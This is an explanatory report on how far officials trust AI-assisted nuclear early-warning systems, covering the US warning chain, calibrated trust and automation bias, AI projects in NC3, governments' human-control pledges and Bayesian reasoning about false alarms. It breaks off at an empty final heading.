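# Human Trust in AI-Assisted Early Warning and Its Effect on Strategic Stability

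## What does it mean to trust a warning system the right amount?

In nuclear strategy, early warning means detecting a missile attack and reporting it to the people who decide on a response. The satellites, radars, computers and staff that do this are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment a government uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first early-warning networks during the Cold War. Computers have processed the sensor data for decades, and military planners now propose to add machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

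A leader may start a nuclear war by believing a false alarm, or lose weapons meant to deter the attack by disbelieving a true one. The public sources on how alarms are relayed are declassified instructions, policy primers and the accounts of former officers. The theory of trust in machines comes from other fields, mostly research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. Nobody has observed an officer judging a real nuclear missile attack, because none has taken place.

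### From launch to leader

The American chain is the best documented. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the chain's governing requirement as "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order and must never launch without one. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust during the boost phase, while its engines burn. In mid-course, after the engines have stopped, ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the missile. Heat and radar echoes are different physical signals, so whatever causes a false reading in one sensor is unlikely to cause the same false reading in the other. The rule that two such sensors should confirm an attack is called dual phenomenology.

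US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, divided the work between sensor and command centre into three parts in a 2011 instruction, later released in redacted form. Hayes (2026) examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Detection means distinguishing a launch from background such as the aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means using location, direction and other factors to identify which launches threaten the United States and its interests. Notification means passing the result to command centres. STRATCOM's staff can tune the balance between catching every event and sending fewer mistaken reports, but the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated", according to the instruction. Newer procedures may have replaced this one. Hayes also cites a figure of six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley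 Space Force Base in Colorado, so the launches officers deal with daily turn out to be harmless.

Much of the initial assessment is already automated. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), software raises an alert when the data cross preset thresholds, then calculates trajectories, likely impact points and time to target, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases for signs of a false alarm. Such software is a decision-support system, meaning that it analyses data and offers an assessment that a person may accept or reject. People then check the result. In the Cold War procedure described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the duty director at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD, run jointly by the United States and Canada) contacted sensor sites around the world to establish whether the threat was valid,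 while the Pentagon opened a conference call between command posts.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), written by a former US missile launch officer, sets out the whole launch decision sequence for a Russian missile that takes a little under half an hour to arrive. The schedule is one expert's reconstruction, not an official account.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
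| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's plume and transmits the data to warning teams |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the President and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the President on the threat and the response options |
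| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The President hears updates, deliberates and may consult |
| 17–17.5 | The President chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–22 | The Pentagon transmits the launch order, and crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

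In Blair's timeline, warning teams have about three minutes after the first detection to state their confidence, and the President's notification depends on that statement. Radar evidence comes later, and by the time this second kind of sensor has confirmed anything, the STRATCOM commander has already briefed the President. This timeline is hard to reconcile with Saltini and colleagues, who write that in the United States an alert is triggered only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that two different sources must confirm the missile before the United States *retaliates*, which fits the timeline better. If that is right, the two-sensor requirement, known as dual phenomenology, applies to the launch decision but not to the first briefing, and the President's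 first impression may rest on infrared data and an officer's confidence.

Few people take part in the judgement. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers are supposed to join the emergency conference, but the authority to order a launch belongs to the President (Congressional Research Service, 2024). According to Blair, advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and those who do join only listen unless the President asks for their views.

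A missile fired from a submarine can arrive much sooner, because the submarine can approach the coast first. Blair gives no separate schedule for that case, but his figures allow a rough calculation. The last land-based missile leaves its silo about ten minutes after the President's order, so launching all of them before impact requires an order about ten minutes ahead. For a 27-minute flight, the deadline is minute 17, which matches Blair's schedule. For an illustrative 15-minute flight, it would be minute 5, one minute after the first confidence report. The timing in a real crisis would differ somewhat, since radars might detect a closer launch earlier, but there would still be little time to wait for a second sensor. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight.

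### Why belief in the alarm carries so much weight

All this haste serves launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles on evidence that an attack is coming, before it lands. American documents often use the term "launch under attack" for much the same thing. The option appeals to planners because silos cannot move, so an attacker who knows where they are can aim at them. A 1968 history from Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that a "fire on warning doctrine" was the best military answer to Soviet submarines that might strike the missile fields (National Security Archive, 2019). Early radars had offered about fifteen minutes' notice, and satellites made the option more workable in the early 1970s.

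A government that launches on warning must act on what its sensors, software and officers report, before any warhead has exploded on its soil to confirm the attack. If the report is wrong, the government cannot call back the ballistic missiles it has launched.

The pressure to launch on warning depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A state that knows it has this capability gains little by hurrying. When every side is in this position, the result is strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War is still possible, but according to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, wars should then happen only when someone deliberately chooses them. Conversely, governments that come to fear for their forces may adopt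 launch on warning. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the introduction to the collection that includes Horowitz's essay, lists this as one of several possible reactions.

In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin to fire at minute 35 to 40, after the Russian warheads have started to land. A submarine that the enemy cannot find does not need an early order to survive, so a President who doubts the alarm and waits risks losing the silo-based missiles and perhaps much of the command system, but probably not the power to retaliate. Doubting a warning is therefore much safer for a state with a well-hidden fleet than for one whose weapons sit in places the enemy has mapped, or whose leaders think that one strike could kill them and cut their communications. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and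 Nuclear Command and Control* that AI-enhanced tracking of submarines and mobile launchers could weaken the confidence that lets leaders wait. He also notes that in other scenarios leaders may have days or weeks. But the short timetable is becoming less unique to the old superpowers. The Jamestown Foundation describes China as developing its own early-warning counterstrike posture, which would allow it to respond before incoming warheads detonate.

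### Trust, reliance and calibration

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a decision or an act. Lee and See (2004) separated these in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve his or her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the act of letting the machine's output determine what one does. They linked the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an act if circumstances permit. Other researchers define trust as the intention itself, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. Lee and See objected that this confuses trust with other things that affect what people do, such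 as workload and confidence in their own skill.

Separating trust from reliance is useful in early warning because how much people trust a report can easily differ from how they act on it. A watch officer might privately doubt a satellite report and still pass it on because the procedure demands an answer within minutes. A President might fully believe the same report and still decline to launch. A survey that asks people how much they trust a system measures their attitude, while an experiment that records whether they take its advice measures reliance, so neither result can substitute for the other.

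Calibrated trust is confidence in a system that matches how well it performs in the conditions at hand. Lee and See drew it as a diagonal line on a graph of a person's trust against the machine's capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, which leads people to use the machine where they should not, and points below it represent distrust, which leads them to reject good help. The right amount of trust therefore varies with the system, from great confidence in an excellent sensor to slight confidence in a poor one.

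Two further terms describe how trust can fail to match capability. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in confidence, as when an officer feels much the same about a good sensor and a mediocre one. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine. The STRATCOM instruction shows why specificity matters, though Hayes does not use the word. The same infrared satellites feed two warning services. The strategic service, which reports to the President, has to be "unambiguous". The theatre service warns troops abroad about shorter-range missiles that arrive very quickly, so commanders there chose speed and accept, in the instruction's words, an "increased likelihood of false event reports". An officer who moved from one service to the other with the same level of confidence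 would be miscalibrated, even though the satellites had not changed. Hayes is also sceptical of the strategic standard, because he thinks real-world information is normally degraded and designing procedures around unambiguous information is often misleading.

Lee and See found three bases for trust in the literature: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works, and whether the method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether it is being used as they intended). For nuclear warning, the record of performance is uneven. Test firings, space launches and regional wars give a long record of detecting missiles, but there is no record of recognising a large nuclear attack. Horowitz makes the related point that algorithms would have to learn from simulated data because there are no real cases. An officer's confidence that a system would recognise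 such an attack therefore has to depend on understanding how it works and on faith in its designers, and neither is easy to check during an alert.

People who are inclined to trust machines do not necessarily trust them too much. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, recounted by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of the machine's failures in one condition, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how capable the machine is, but say the idea needs further study.

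Machine calibration is a property of a model's stated probabilities, whereas calibrated trust is a property of the person using the model. A model is calibrated when those probabilities match how often it is right, so answers given with 90 per cent confidence should be correct nine times in ten. An officer can ignore the figures of a perfectly calibrated model, but one who has learned that a model's "99 per cent" is right only six times in ten, and discounts it accordingly, has calibrated trust in a badly calibrated machine. Image-recognition and similar algorithms often report a confidence level with their answer, as Horowitz notes, so future warning teams may have to judge the machine's stated confidence before they state their own.

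### Four outcomes, and the cost of doubt

On each occasion the system is right or wrong, and the person follows it or does not, which gives four outcomes. Each outcome differs depending on whether the system reports an attack or reports none.

| Outcome | The system reports an attack | The system reports no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Following right advice | Leaders recognise a real attack | Leaders stay calm, correctly |
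| Following wrong advice | Leaders believe a false alarm | Nobody notices a missed attack until it lands |
| Rejecting right advice | Leaders dismiss a real attack | Leaders convince themselves that an attack is coming when none is |
| Rejecting wrong advice | Staff catch a false alarm | Staff recognise an attack that the sensors missed |

A single outcome is weak evidence about anyone's calibration. An officer who knows that a system is right 95 times in 100, and follows it every time, will still follow wrong advice five times. A correct decision can also be the result of luck. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a computer warning of American missiles as a malfunction, but that one decision does not show whether he would have judged the next alarm equally well. Calibration can be measured only over many cases, which is one reason researchers study it in tasks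 that people can repeat. Calibrated trust also does not determine what to do. Two leaders who give an alarm the same chance of being true may reasonably act differently if one has submarines at sea and the other does not. The chance that a given alarm is true depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand.

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated system more than its performance warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or report from the system. For example, the British Post Office prosecuted 736 of its branch managers over losses that a faulty accounting system had produced, because officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers were stealing than that the software was wrong. In an error of omission, a person fails to act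 because the system gave no alert. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See describe, fits this pattern. The crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In nuclear warning, an operator could make the first error by believing a false alarm, or the second by no longer looking for an attack because the system shows none.

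Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject or discount algorithmic advice they should follow. Lee and See also describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Kahn and colleagues describe a military case involving the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, in which a bias against the automation caused the harm. Horowitz uses the term "trust gap" for periods when a technology works better than its users think.

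Distrusting a warning system can lead to nuclear war, as the right-hand column of the table shows, even though an officer who doubts every alarm will never start a war over a false one. Suppose that in a tense week a government's intelligence staff expect an attack, the satellites show no launches, and the leader has stopped believing the satellites. Somebody suggests that the enemy has blinded them. The leader then disregards the system's correct reading, which is the best available reason to hold fire, and may strike first at an enemy who has launched no missiles. A secure second-strike force reduces the consequences of dismissing a real attack, because the government can still retaliate afterwards. It also weakens the motive for striking first in that tense week, but it cannot replace the information the leader has ignored.

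## Where does AI enter early warning today, and what have governments promised?

Most of the automation in American missile warning follows rules that programmers wrote. Companies and military offices are developing machine learning for parts of the work, and staff elsewhere in the US government already use language models whose output could reach a president indirectly. Governments' promises deal mainly with a later stage, the decision to launch.

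The evidence on these systems is weaker than that on the American chain of command. It consists of commanders' testimony, press reports of contracts and plans, and the judgement of former officials. None of it measures how well a system performs or how much its users trust it. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Biden's National Security Council, calls each country's integration of AI into its military "obviously a well-kept secret" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

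### Rules, learned patterns and generated text

Rule-based automation has been part of missile warning since the 1960s. A programmer sets the conditions for an alert, such as how bright a heat source must be and for how long, and the software reports whatever meets them. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that such a system gives consistent results because it follows the same rules each time. After a false alarm, engineers can look up which condition the data met.

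Machine learning does not use the written conditions. Engineers give the software many labelled examples, perhaps the heat traces of missiles, aircraft and wildfires, and it adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels. Many current systems do this with a neural network, a large set of simple calculations linked in layers. Messmer says that the decisions of such networks are hard to understand and cannot necessarily be replicated. Understanding them is probably the bigger problem for early warning, because a finished network whose settings no longer change will normally give the same answer to identical data. Nobody can point to the rule behind that answer, because nobody wrote one. Officers therefore have much less information if they want to base their trust on how a system works, which Lee and See called process.

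A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can summarise reports or answer questions in fluent prose. It can also present made-up claims as fluently as facts. Such models seem more likely to enter nuclear decisions through staff work than through the analysis of sensor data, which suits smaller, specialised networks better. A commander who says that a headquarters uses "AI" could mean anything from a specialised network to a chatbot.

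### Five tasks in the American system

A warning system must first detect a launch in the sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the American systems now in service as semi-automated, with people interpreting what the software detects. The best-documented use of machine learning is still a development project. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was writing software for the US Space Force, which operates the warning satellites, to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi's source is a press report about the software's development, which does not establish that officers now use it or that it works.

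Agahi also describes two proposals for checking an alarm. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles. It could also monitor the sensors for unusual readings that suggest a fault, which would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. The second proposal is more modest because the software would only have to assess whether the equipment is working properly, not whether an attack is under way.

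Fusion means combining data from several sensors, and sometimes intelligence reports, into one picture. Older software already does some of this when it checks missile tracks against intelligence databases. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, announced plans for a more ambitious system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss. The announcement is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but not of how well the system would perform. Designers would have to preserve the two-sensor rule of dual phenomenology, because officers who see a single combined score may not be able to tell whether both sensors contributed to it.

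Prediction starts before any launch, when analysts look for signs that an adversary is preparing to attack, such as missile units leaving their bases or unusual orders to troops. Public evidence suggests that using machines to predict a *nuclear* attack is only a proposal, and the closest existing use is in conventional war. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, who wrote a 2024 article on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. Agahi reports that the US military also used it there to identify possible targets. The same tools could easily influence an analyst's view of what a nuclear-armed adversary intends. Shanahan warns that an adversary could exploit this, for instance by faking video of a leader's statement or using language models to write disinformation that distorts the warning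 indicators.

Tracking an adversary's mobile missiles and submarines is separate from warning of a launch, but it affects how long a government dares to wait once a warning arrives. Shanahan presents continuous AI tracking of these forces as a scenario, not a current capability. Some of the technology exists. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, has deployed computer vision models that recognise objects in images. But following every launcher continuously is much harder than recognising one in a photograph, and a submerged submarine does not appear in ordinary images. ChinaTalk likewise treats AI that could reveal submarines underwater as a future capability.

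Language models come in at the stage of summarising information for leaders or recommending what they should do. Shanahan reports pilot projects across American federal agencies and lists several officially approved models, including Claude Gov, Defense Llama, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. These are for general government work, and no public evidence shows that any of them drafts warning assessments or nuclear options for the President. In September 2025 Shanahan judged even the most advanced models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, though that judgement may soon be out of date. He worries that models could influence nuclear planning indirectly. An analyst might use a model for a routine assessment, a second office might quote the assessment, and by the time it reaches nuclear planners nobody may remember where it came from. He wants officials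 to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

### How far has the United States gone?

Informed people have described AI's role in nuclear operations very differently. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 systems or formal nuclear decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". In March 2026 the commander of STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Depp and Scharre, also in 2026, thought that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office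 work, but that some nuclear work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3.

The commander credited AI with helping to analyse "vast data streams", but he did not name the data, the type of software or the task. STRATCOM plans and directs nuclear forces as well as warning of attacks, so he may not have been referring to early warning. He was also describing the command's part in a Pentagon initiative to create an "AI-first" workforce, which gave him a reason to stress how much AI the command used. Depp and Scharre were discussing priorities, and a department as large as the Pentagon can still do a good deal of work on a low priority.

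Shanahan's claim is harder to reconcile with the Northrop Grumman project, since most definitions of NC3 include warning satellites. He may have had formal nuclear procedures in mind, or the software may be for the theatre service, which warns troops abroad, rather than the strategic one. The public evidence shows, at most, that several lines of work are bringing machine learning closer to use in American nuclear warning. Nobody outside the government can say whether it is already in use there.

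AI would probably enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) piece by piece. The United States is modernising its NC3, but Shanahan notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. The boundary of the nuclear system is also becoming less distinct. In October 2024 the commander of American nuclear forces spoke of AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Such integration would give software built for conventional war more routes into nuclear planning.

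Officials and outside analysts sometimes want different things from AI. Messmer hopes that faster analysis would give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping AI subordinate to human authority. If software saves three minutes in the warning centre, a president could use them to deliberate, or the military could come to expect a decision three minutes sooner.

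### Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states

Public sources give little basis for labelling any of the five tasks as in service, tested or planned in the other eight nuclear-armed states. They mostly describe speeches, votes and a few older systems.

Russia inherited Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership. Perimeter shows that Moscow has long accepted some automation in its nuclear command. But it predates modern machine learning and concerns launching missiles more than assessing warnings, so it is not evidence that Russian warning officers now use machine learning. China, according to the Jamestown Foundation, is still building the early-warning system for its new counterstrike posture. It could therefore design machine learning into the system from the start, though whether it is doing so is not public.

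Britain and France have made written commitments to human control. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India's representative told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". This states a principle about the decision but doesn't describe India's warning software. Even less is on record about Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Such secrecy creates its own risk because rivals have to guess. Shanahan thinks the perception that a state is handing parts of its nuclear system to AI could be destabilising, even if it is false.

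### The words of the promises

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body advising the US government, recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk that when he proposed a statement to that effect that year, Defense Department officials found it odd. He thinks the commitment got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main statement of nuclear policy, partly because the officials had more pressing concerns.

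Several other texts followed. The United States, Britain and France submitted a joint working paper to the United Nations in 2022. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, issued matching statements in November 2024. Congress put a short statement of policy into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. The fullest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The table compares what each text requires people to control.

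| Text | Requirement | Stage it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" | Information, decision and execution |
| US, British and French working paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Information, decision and execution |
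| US and Chinese statements, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI must not compromise the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear decision | Execution |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems | The whole system, in general terms |

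A human is in the loop when a person must act before a system's output takes effect. The commitments in the two 2022 texts are unusually broad because they include the word "informing", and a missile warning plainly informs a decision to retaliate. But neither commitment specifies which actions are "critical" or what the person must be able to do. An officer with three minutes to confirm a computer's assessment, and no independent way to check it, would still count as in the loop. Shanahan also points out that the joint paper does not mention AI. Its promise therefore applies to any technology, but it gives no guidance on the particular difficulties of machine-learning software. An early draft of the US-sponsored Political Declaration on military AI contained much the same commitment, but its sponsors removed it before publication.

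Vaddi calls the US-Chinese wording "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the American policy. He describes it as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, not an agreement. He still considers it a win for arms control diplomacy between the two countries, and McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. Commentators often overstate the wording. Messmer, for example, writes that the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. The published sentence requires only that people control the decision, and a leader could meet that requirement while following an AI system's recommendation exactly.

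American law is no stronger on warning. The 2025 act covers how forces carry out an order after the President has given it, by which time the warning has already influenced the decision. The act is also a declaration of policy with no compliance test or penalty, and Congress can revise it in a later defence act.

### The votes at the United Nations

Resolution 80/23 comes closest to describing misplaced trust. Its preamble expresses concern that AI could bring "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and leave less time to respond. The dangers it names include automation bias and hallucinations, which are made-up claims that language models present as fact. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also calls for confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals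 take to lower the risk of unintended war, such as notification or information sharing.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against. That includes France and Britain, whose own promise the resolution quotes with approval, so refusing to support the text does not necessarily mean rejecting human control. Mennesson and Harjani believe the vote entrenched existing concerns about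 regulating how these states use nuclear weapons.

A companion resolution on military AI in general won much more support, passing by 167 votes to 5 with five abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. The contrast between the two votes suggests that several nuclear-armed states are willing to discuss military AI at the UN as long as the subject is not their nuclear forces. The companion resolution led to a first informal meeting in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as an exchange about risks and opportunities.

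Resolution 80/23 put the nuclear question on the Assembly's agenda again for the session that opened in 2026, but did not commit members to a second resolution. The clearest international text on early warning that year came from outside the Assembly. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their declaration referred to AI in "early warning systems", which are not named in resolution 80/23. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The declaration therefore records what states without nuclear weapons want, and does not change how any warning centre operates.

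### Controlling the decision and controlling the information

A government can keep all these promises and still leave much of the judgement to software. Suppose a machine-learning filter removes the missile tracks it classifies as false, and a fusion program combines the remaining infrared and radar data into one estimate. A language model then condenses that estimate and the week's intelligence into half a page for the President. Officers approve the estimate, the President reads the half page and orders retaliation, and crews carry out the order.

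A person made the decision, as the US-Chinese statement requires, and people executed it, as American law requires. Officers also approved the warning, which arguably satisfies the word "informing" in the 2022 texts. But if the fusion program was wrong, nobody involved had a good chance of noticing. The President could have rejected the recommendation, but only by going against the only available account of events.

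Human approval is an even weaker safeguard against what the software leaves out, because an officer can question only the alarms that reach the screen. If the filter wrongly discards the tracks of real missiles, the officer will miss the attack unless somebody also examines the rejected data.

Some of the influential software may be outside the nuclear system. Shanahan mainly argues that intelligence tools, conventional weapons and ordinary information networks all supply information that leaders act on, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped it. A promise about NC3 would not cover these systems, even if a government kept it strictly.

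McGuire calls "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" reading of American policy, although excluding AI from the whole process would be the simplest way to close the gap. He argues that AI must be present throughout NC3 because it will greatly improve early warning and detection, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the President. The argument is serious, since a filter that removed false tracks would spare leaders some false alarms. His reading also implies that the people who wrote the American promise expected machine assessments to reach the President. The protection then depends on whether the officers in between can tell a good assessment from a bad one, and the promises set no minimum for the time, training or independent evidence those officers must have.

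## How much should a decision-maker believe an alarm?

An alarm from a very accurate warning system can still be almost certainly false. The chance that it is true depends on how often the system catches a real attack, how often it reports one that isn't happening, and how likely an attack was before the alarm (the base rate). Probability theory shows how to combine these quantities, but their values must come from elsewhere. The evidence on this question consists of arithmetic on invented numbers and mathematical models that researchers built from Cold War records of American alarms. These are calculations of what an officer ought to believe, so they don't show how officers actually judge alarms.

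### Updating the odds

Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to use in this form. Write P(alarm | attack) for the probability of an alarm given that an attack is happening. The probability that an attack and an alarm occur on the same day is P(attack) × P(alarm | attack). It is also P(alarm) × P(attack | alarm), so the two expressions are equal. The same equation holds for days without an attack, and dividing one equation by the other cancels P(alarm):

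P(attack | alarm) / P(no attack | alarm) = [P(attack) / P(no attack)] × [P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack)]

The odds of an attack after the alarm are the odds before the alarm multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an alarm is when there is an attack than when there is none.

A hypothetical satellite system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. If the base rate is one attack in a million days, an alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1 to 999,999 to 990 to 999,999, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Over a million days, the system would produce about 1,000 false alarms and probably catch the one attack, which gives the same answer. If a crisis raises the base rate to one attack in 1,000 days, the same alarm gives odds of 990 to 999, or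 a probability of about 50 per cent.

Anyone who concludes that a "99 per cent accurate" alarm is 99 per cent likely to be true has ignored the base rate. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) illustrates this mistake with a search for extraterrestrial life that picks up a million radio signals, ten of them artificial. An algorithm that correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of each kind would probably find all ten, but it would also mislabel about 1,000 natural signals as artificial, so only about 1 per cent of its discoveries would be real.

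Machine learning could help by raising the likelihood ratio. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the case that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, partly because it can process so much data quickly. Marsh's master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), argued that reducing one type of error necessarily increases the other. Marsh is right when the data and software stay the same, because staff can then only make the system more or less sensitive, but better data or software can reduce both errors.

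Even with far fewer false alarms, however, officers should expect nearly every alarm on a quiet day to be false. If the invented system gave a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, an alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be true in a crisis, but only about 1 per cent likely on a quiet day, when the base rate is low.

The base rate changes as intelligence comes in. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an analyst who repeats the calculation with each new report, using the previous result as the new base rate. The analyst must also decide when to warn. Waiting for more reports makes a false alert less likely, but it can leave too little time to respond.

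### When two sensors make the same mistake

Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, is powerful because independent likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a radar as good as the satellite also reports an attack, and its errors are independent of the satellite's. The combined likelihood ratio is then 990 × 990, or about 980,000. The table shows how likely the attack is to be real in each case.

| Base rate | Satellite alone | Satellite and independent radar | Satellite and a radar that repeats half its false alarms |
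|---|---|---|---|
| One attack in 1,000,000 days | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| One attack in 1,000 days | 50% | 99.9% | 66% |

In the last column the radar still reports 99 per cent of attacks, but it also repeats 50 per cent of the satellite's false alarms, so its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of about 2 instead of 990. Even if the radar repeated only one in a hundred of the satellite's false alarms, a double alarm on a quiet day would be true about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

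Software that combines satellite and radar data can introduce shared errors even if the sensors have few in common. For example, after a satellite reports a launch, the program might search the missile's expected path and accept fainter radar echoes there than elsewhere. This helps the radar find real missiles, but it also makes a mistaken radar report more likely when the satellite report is mistaken.

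Training can have a similar effect. Suppose engineers train one neural network on both kinds of data, and all the simulated attacks come from a few known missile bases. The network may learn to treat anything unusual near those bases as a missile, whether it appears as heat or as an echo. Both this example and the previous one are hypothetical, but faults in the computers that handle warning data have occurred. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time among past causes of false indications. Such a fault can produce a convincing attack on the screen even when both sensors are working properly.

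Procedures can also count the same evidence twice. The paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes Blair's earlier account of how NORAD reached its assessments in the Cold War. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence report. In a crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so a positive sign from either the satellites or the radars could be enough.

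Strategic intelligence is a legitimate reason to raise the base rate. But an officer who raises the base rate because of a crisis and then also treats the crisis as a second sensor counts the crisis twice. In the invented example, a single satellite alarm during a crisis is about 50 per cent likely to be true, yet under the rule Blair described, NORAD could have reported it with high confidence. NORAD was also worried enough about saboteurs disabling a sensor to treat an unexplained outage during a crisis as a sign of attack.

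Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia require warnings from both kinds of sensor in quiet times but from only one in a crisis. Such a change could explain why published descriptions of the American two-sensor rule disagree. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the real policies are disputed, and that governments may keep them vague on purpose to complicate an enemy's planning.

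### How probable is probable enough?

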